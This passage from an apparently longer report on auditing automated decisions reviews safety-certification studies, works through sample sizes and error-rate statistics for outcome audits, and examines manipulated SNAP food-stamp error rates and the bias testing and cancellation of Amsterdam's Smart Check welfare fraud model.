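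*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found much less in Spain. It used a government survey in which managers at 5,147 organisations reported accidents over the previous two years. The 1,898 certified organisations had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at the others, and 0.8 serious accidents, compared with 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. The certified organisations had more fatal accidents, 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 at the others, and that difference was statistically significant.

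The survey indicated that certification was more common in dangerous industries, and fatal accidents are so rare that a few firms can dominate the average. A single survey can't separate these influences from the effect of certification, so it doesn't show that certification causes deaths.

The Spanish and American results on selection may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The Spanish figures combine all industries, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces. A building company has more reason than an estate agent to seek a safety certificate, so certified firms as a whole can have more deaths than uncertified ones. Among building companies, the safer ones may still be the most likely to apply.

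Earlier studies that Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues reviewed also disagree, partly because of their sample sizes. Studies of 149 Spanish firms and 37 Croatian firms reported fewer accidents after certification. Two that found no improvement covered four companies in Colombia and six in Iran, too few to reliably detect a 20% fall. They also cite a matched study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, in which injury rates fell slightly after firms adopted ISO 9001, a quality-management standard that isn't mainly about safety. Orderly procedures may therefore prevent some accidents even when nobody wrote them for that purpose.

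### Which features go with success

The table sets these results side by side. The last column judges how well each study can show that the check caused the result.

| Check | What was checked | Who measured the results | Estimated effect | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private accreditation instead of state inspection, US hospitals | Mostly staffing, policies and procedures | Medicare | 0.4 points fewer deaths among medical patients, not clearly more than chance; none in surgery | Weak: very different hospitals at one point in time, all of them inspected |
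| Surprise accreditation visits, US hospitals | The same, with inspectors present | Medicare | Fewer deaths during the visit, then a return to the earlier rate | Fairly strong: each hospital compared with itself |
| Process measures, US hospitals | Whether patients received recommended treatments | Medicare | 0.6 points fewer heart attack deaths after 30 days, and smaller differences for other conditions | Weak on causes: one year, and better hospitals may score higher |
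| Certification of PIP's implants | The manufacturer's quality system | French authorities, after the implants were on sale | No estimate; the audits did not expose the fraud | Very weak: one case |
| Planning laws, 14 US states | Whether plants reviewed their processes and set goals | The plants themselves | Larger falls in toxic releases | Moderate: changes compared with those at other plants |
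| Pollution-prevention programmes, US states | Mostly help and publicity, with some reporting duties | The plants themselves | Releases 11–15% lower | Moderate: states started at different times |
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Safety processes and procedures | Employers, in reports to a federal statistics agency | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses | Moderate to fairly strong: matched workplaces, before and after |
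| OHSAS 18001, Spain | Safety processes and procedures | Managers, in a survey | No clear fall in minor or serious accidents | Weak: industries mixed together, no earlier figures |

The table gives only limited support to the idea that procedural checks work best where each step has a known link to the result. Hospital process measures had the clearest link, since trials had tested many of the treatments, but the differences in deaths were small. Most hospitals may already have been giving the treatments to most patients, which would leave little room for improvement. The planning laws prescribed no particular step, and releases still fell. A plant that has to look for its own problems may find some that a checklist would miss.

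Independent measurement of results has a better record. It can let researchers judge inspections fairly, as Medicare's data do for hospitals, or it can make companies believe that someone could catch a false report. The first use doesn't by itself give a hospital a reason to improve, but the second may change behaviour. That would explain why plants responded to reporting penalties only for chemicals that regulators could monitor. It also fits the Gujarat experiment, in which repeat checks were part of the package that reduced false reports. Yet the American workplaces reported fewer injuries with certifiers they probably paid themselves, so an independent auditor may not always be necessary.

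Unannounced inspections helped hospital patients while the inspectors were there. They might also have exposed PIP, but nobody can know that. All the hospitals in Lam and colleagues' study received unannounced inspections, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

The organisation's own interest may matter more than any of these. An employer loses working days to injuries, and a factory loses money on wasted chemicals, so both save by fixing the problems a procedure reveals. PIP, by contrast, profited from the fault that an inspection should have found, and the benefits agency likewise gains from its wrongful refusals. If this is the important difference, the results from factories and workplaces are too optimistic a guide to automated refusals.

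The table's eight rows can't show which explanation is right. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so the table couldn't cover every combination even if the studies were equally good. The sectors also differ in what they count as a result and in how easily anyone can improve it. To find out which feature matters, a regulator would have to vary one at a time. For example, it could require a randomly chosen half of deployers to trace how their software reaches its decisions, then have independent staff re-decide a sample of cases from both halves.

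## Audits that test whether decisions are correct

In an outcome audit, the auditor can draw cases at random and have qualified people decide each one again from the evidence. These reviewers shouldn't see the original decision, because they might follow it, as the students in Skitka's study often followed their automated aid. The share of cases in which the two decisions differ is an estimate of the error rate.

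The sample should include approvals as well as refusals. Ho and colleagues, in their report on quality assurance in American agencies, note that in some programmes only people who lost can appeal, so mistaken approvals seldom come to light. An audit that concentrates on approvals can miss mistaken refusals. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, targeted its reviews at judges who were particularly inclined to award benefits. A judge could make a review less likely by refusing more people, whether or not they were entitled. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme.

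### How many cases an auditor needs

An auditor who only wants to find out whether software has a fault can use a small sample. If the benefits agency's software mishandles one claim in ten, a random sample of 30 claims has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mishandled claim.

Showing that decisions have improved takes far more. Suppose the agency changes its software and the error rate falls from 10% to 7%. By the usual standards, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there was none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases she needs from before the change, and again from after it, is

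(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This comes to about 1,350 cases in each group. At an hour per case, the 2,700 cases would occupy one person for about a year and a half. A fall from 20% to 10% would take only about 200 cases in each group, so a small deployer can detect large changes but not modest ones.

The auditor can save work by sampling more heavily where she expects errors, provided she corrects for this afterwards. Suppose seasonal workers make 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claims. She decides 200 seasonal claims again and finds 120 errors, then does the same with 200 other claims and finds four. Errors appear in 31% of her sample, but seasonal claims make up half of the sample and only a tenth of all claims. Weighting each group by its share of all claims gives an estimated error rate of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%.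 Ho and colleagues warn that staff who know which cases attract reviewers may pay less attention to the others.

### When qualified people disagree

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the audit counts these as the agency's errors. Suppose that a claim can only succeed or fail, that the agency is wrong in 10% of cases, and that the reviewer is independently wrong in 5%. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of cases. If the agency cut its error rate to 7%, disagreement would fall only to 11.3%, and the auditor would need about 2,400 cases in each group to detect the improvement.

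She can estimate how reliable the reviewers are by giving some cases to two of them. In this example, the two would disagree 9.5% of the time. If they disagreed 30% of the time, the legal standard might be too vague for an error rate to mean much. But comparing reviewers won't reveal a mistake they share with the software, such as dividing yearly earnings by twelve, because they will agree with each other and with the software.

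An auditor can use disagreement between judges to calculate a minimum error rate without deciding any case again. Ho and colleagues mention two disability judges in the same office, with the same population of claimants, one of whom awarded benefits in 89% of cases and the other in 19%. If half of the claims before each judge were valid, the first awarded at least 39 invalid claims in every 100, and the second refused at least 31 valid ones. Together they would have been wrong in at least 35% of cases, and this minimum is the same for any share of valid claims between 19% and 89%. The auditor can't tell from this which judge was closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that each claim has one right answer, whereas Ho and colleagues consider some variation unavoidable when the facts call for judgement.

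A bad method can also produce a correct result. Suppose software refuses a claimant's benefit for March because her average monthly income over the year is too high. If her March payslips are also over the limit, a reviewer will agree with the refusal, but the software can make a wrong decision when her hours change. Ho and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine the reasoning as well as the result, which supports keeping some procedural checks.

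### Outcomes that are missing or late

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a result, or label.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts 700 and 35 of them default. The lender can truthfully say that 95% of its approvals were right. If all 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted, it made 35 mistakes, and if all of them would have repaid, it made 335. Its error rate across all 1,000 decisions is therefore between 3.5% and 33.5%. Watching the 700 borrowers for longer can't reveal how the other 300 would have behaved. Appeal reversals leave a similar gap because they reveal errors only in decisions that people appealed.

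The lender could partly check its rejections by accepting a few of the rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 30 of the 300 and 24 repaid, it could estimate that about 80% of the 300 would have repaid, give or take 14 percentage points. It would lose money on the other six loans. A court could hardly test its bail refusals this way, because it would have to release dangerous defendants.

A cheaper method compares strict and lenient staff who receive similar applicants. Suppose one loan officer accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 35 default, and another accepts 800, of whom 48 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 borrowers account for the 13 additional defaults, so the strict officer was refusing many people who would have repaid. The comparison gives no information about the 200 applicants whom both would refuse.

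Some results arrive too late to be useful. A mortgage may run for 25 years, and the lender will have replaced its software several times by the time the borrower has repaid the loan. The lender could use missed payments in the first year as an early sign of poor decisions, but it could also reduce missed payments by offering every borrower lower payments that year.

The benefits agency has neither problem, because a reviewer with the fruit picker's payslips can check a refusal as easily as an approval, and without waiting.

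### Food stamps and the reported error rate

The American food-stamp programme, now called SNAP, has used an outcome audit for decades. The federal government has paid for the benefits, and the states decide who qualifies. Every year each state checks a random sample of households that receive benefits to see whether they qualified and received the right amount. Federal reviewers then recheck some of these cases. The combined results are used to calculate a payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments.

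This rate covers only households that receive benefits, so a state can wrongly refuse a family without raising it. It also excludes small errors. In 2012 federal officials raised the limit for these from $25 to $50, so a $40 overpayment no longer counted. Changes of this kind helped bring the national rate to a record low of 3.2% in 2013.

States with low or quickly improving error rates earned bonuses, and states with high rates risked penalties. In 2015 USDA OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture, reported that consultants or review committees in all eight states it examined had worked to shrink the errors that state reviewers found. They asked for extra payslips in the hope that a longer average would bring a household's income closer to the figure the state had used. They also looked for expenses that the household had never reported, which in one case reduced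 an overpayment from $164 to $84. One state sent 53 errors to its committee in 2012 and reduced or removed 16, which lowered its reported error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

Rechecking only the decisions marked as wrong distorts the measured error rate, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. The first reviewers miss 20 of these errors and mark 20 correct decisions as wrong, so they report the correct rate of 10%. A second reviewer then rechecks only the 100 marked decisions and accurately clears the 20 that were correct. The reported rate falls to 8% because nobody looked for the 20 errors that the first reviewers missed.

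Virginia admitted in a 2017 settlement that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. The state also admitted that managers told reviewers to find a reason to drop a case if they couldn't find it correct, and that a manager pressured and intimidated reviewers who objected. Wisconsin left verifying information out of the documents it gave to federal officials, according to USDA OIG. Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska will pay feds $2.5 million to settle allegations* (2017) cites a claim on the consultant's old website that 11 states with contracts with her firm received 96% of the 2013 bonus money. The government recovered over $36 million from five states and the consultant, according to the Justice Department's *Louisiana Department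 of Children and Family Services Agrees to Pay*. Louisiana settled without any finding that it was liable.

How much this manipulation lowered the rates is less clear. In seven of the eight states, the reported rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. The federal agency that runs SNAP objected that USDA OIG had not documented other possible causes. USDA OIG replied that it had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained the falls. But a state is probably most likely to hire a consultant after an unusually bad year, and the next year would often have been better anyway. The reductions that USDA OIG could trace to particular cases were each less than 0.6 percentage points.

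USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that a later review found problems with the data in 42 of 53 state agencies, so USDA could not calculate a national error rate for 2015. The 2025 rate was 10.62%, more than three times the 2013 figure. Because the 2013 figure is unreliable, nobody can tell how much of the increase reflects worse decisions.

The federal check was weaker than the repeat readings in Gujarat because Wisconsin could influence what the federal reviewers saw. USDA OIG recommended that the government consider having only federal or outside reviewers check the cases. In 1987, an expert panel had recommended federal reviewers for the same reason.

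A law passed in 2025 makes much more state money depend on the reported error rate. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits (USDA, 2026). The table applies the bands in Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state* to a state whose residents receive $1 billion a year in benefits.

| Reported error rate | State's share | Cost to the state in the first year |
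|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | $150 million |
| Above about 13.3% | Postponed | $0 |

A state at 8.1% could save $50 million by getting its reported rate down to 7.9%, while a state at 13% would save $150 million in the first year by reporting more errors. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) notes that the postponement will benefit Alaska, which had the highest rate, at over 23%. Chance also affects the reported rate. If the rate were a simple count of errors in 1,000 cases, a state with a true rate of 7% would report 8% or more in more than one year in ten.

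The law may still improve decisions. OPB describes a survey in which most state agencies were already analysing the causes of their errors, and many planned to assign more staff to eliminating them. It also reports that some states could end food aid, which would eliminate the benefits as well as the errors. In the two-effort model, the law gives an agency more reason to decide correctly only to the extent that the reported error rate follows the true one. The incentive also works with a long delay. The first payments may depend on the 2025 rates, which mostly reflect how states worked before the law existed, according to APHSA's *Special Statement Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates*.

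### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit applicants' homes. Officials still made the final decision about benefits, but the model's risk score largely determined who came under suspicion.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam followed almost every recommendation for responsible AI. It chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain, based them on 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the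 effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much. One official would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide. But in March 2022, a committee that included welfare recipients called for the project to end, saying it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate.

The city also tested the results. It ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts investigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The team changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and most of its bias by nationality disappeared.

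In a live pilot in 2023, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was biased in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on tests that its journalists designed and the city ran on its own data. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It mostly increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

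The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to the summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may differ because one uses the share of flags that are wrong and the other uses the number of people wrongly flagged. For example, if caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications, 40 of them wrongly, and the model flags 100, 54 of them wrongly, the share of wrong flags falls from 57% to 54%, but 14 more people face a needless investigation. The model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

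The pilot may also have been too small to show whether the model was biased. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to detect the difference reliably. Amsterdam has only about 35,000 people on welfare, so a few months of new applications were probably not enough.

Whether a model looks biased also depends on how the auditor measures error. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, so it was biased against non-Dutch people by the city's chosen measure. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. An auditor who can choose the measure after seeing the results could report bias against either group.

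The ground truth was also weak. The experts judged whether an application was worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. This is the selective labels problem again, because the city didn't know what investigators would have found in the applications they never examined.

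In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because he could not be certain the model would not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also argued that the city hadn't shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk. The official approvals would have let the project continue, but the test of results could end it because the team knew the city would cancel a model whose bias they couldn't correct. The childcare benefit scandal had also recently brought down the Dutch government, so a city in another country might have continued despite the same results.

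The Algorithm Register's entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as able to judge applications better than staff. An auditor who checked only that the city had published an entry would find nothing wrong.

### What a combined audit needs

To decide a case again, a reviewer needs the original evidence, the software version, its result, any change a person made and, where relevant, what happened afterwards. These records can be hard to keep. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate how it had split its data for training and testing. A procedural check helps if the auditor picks a few files and confirms that an outsider could decide those cases again. Evidence from employers or banks is better than the deployer's own summary, which may repeat the software's mistake.

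The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list of decisions, and someone other than the deployer should choose and pay her. Otherwise she has the same reason to find few errors as the state food-stamp reviewers and the attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. If she examines apparent errors twice, she should also re-examine some of the apparently correct decisions. She should also publish how many cases she dropped. If she draws 1,000 cases, drops 50 and finds 60 errors in the rest, the reported rate is 6.3%, but the sample's true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 11%. Reporting that range would make a deployer gain much less from having awkward cases dropped.

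Someone also has to act on the errors. Ho and colleagues report that by the early 2000s the Social Security Administration had learned that its judges' decisions were repeatedly sent back for much the same reasons, and that this had not changed the judges' behaviour much. Later quality reviews traced some persistent errors to unclear policy, which the agency then clarified. The benefits agency would have to correct its software, rerun its past refusals and pay the people it owed. A new random sample would then show whether the correction had worked. The benefits agency will still prefer a low error count, so it should have no part in drawing the sample or deciding which cases count as errors.
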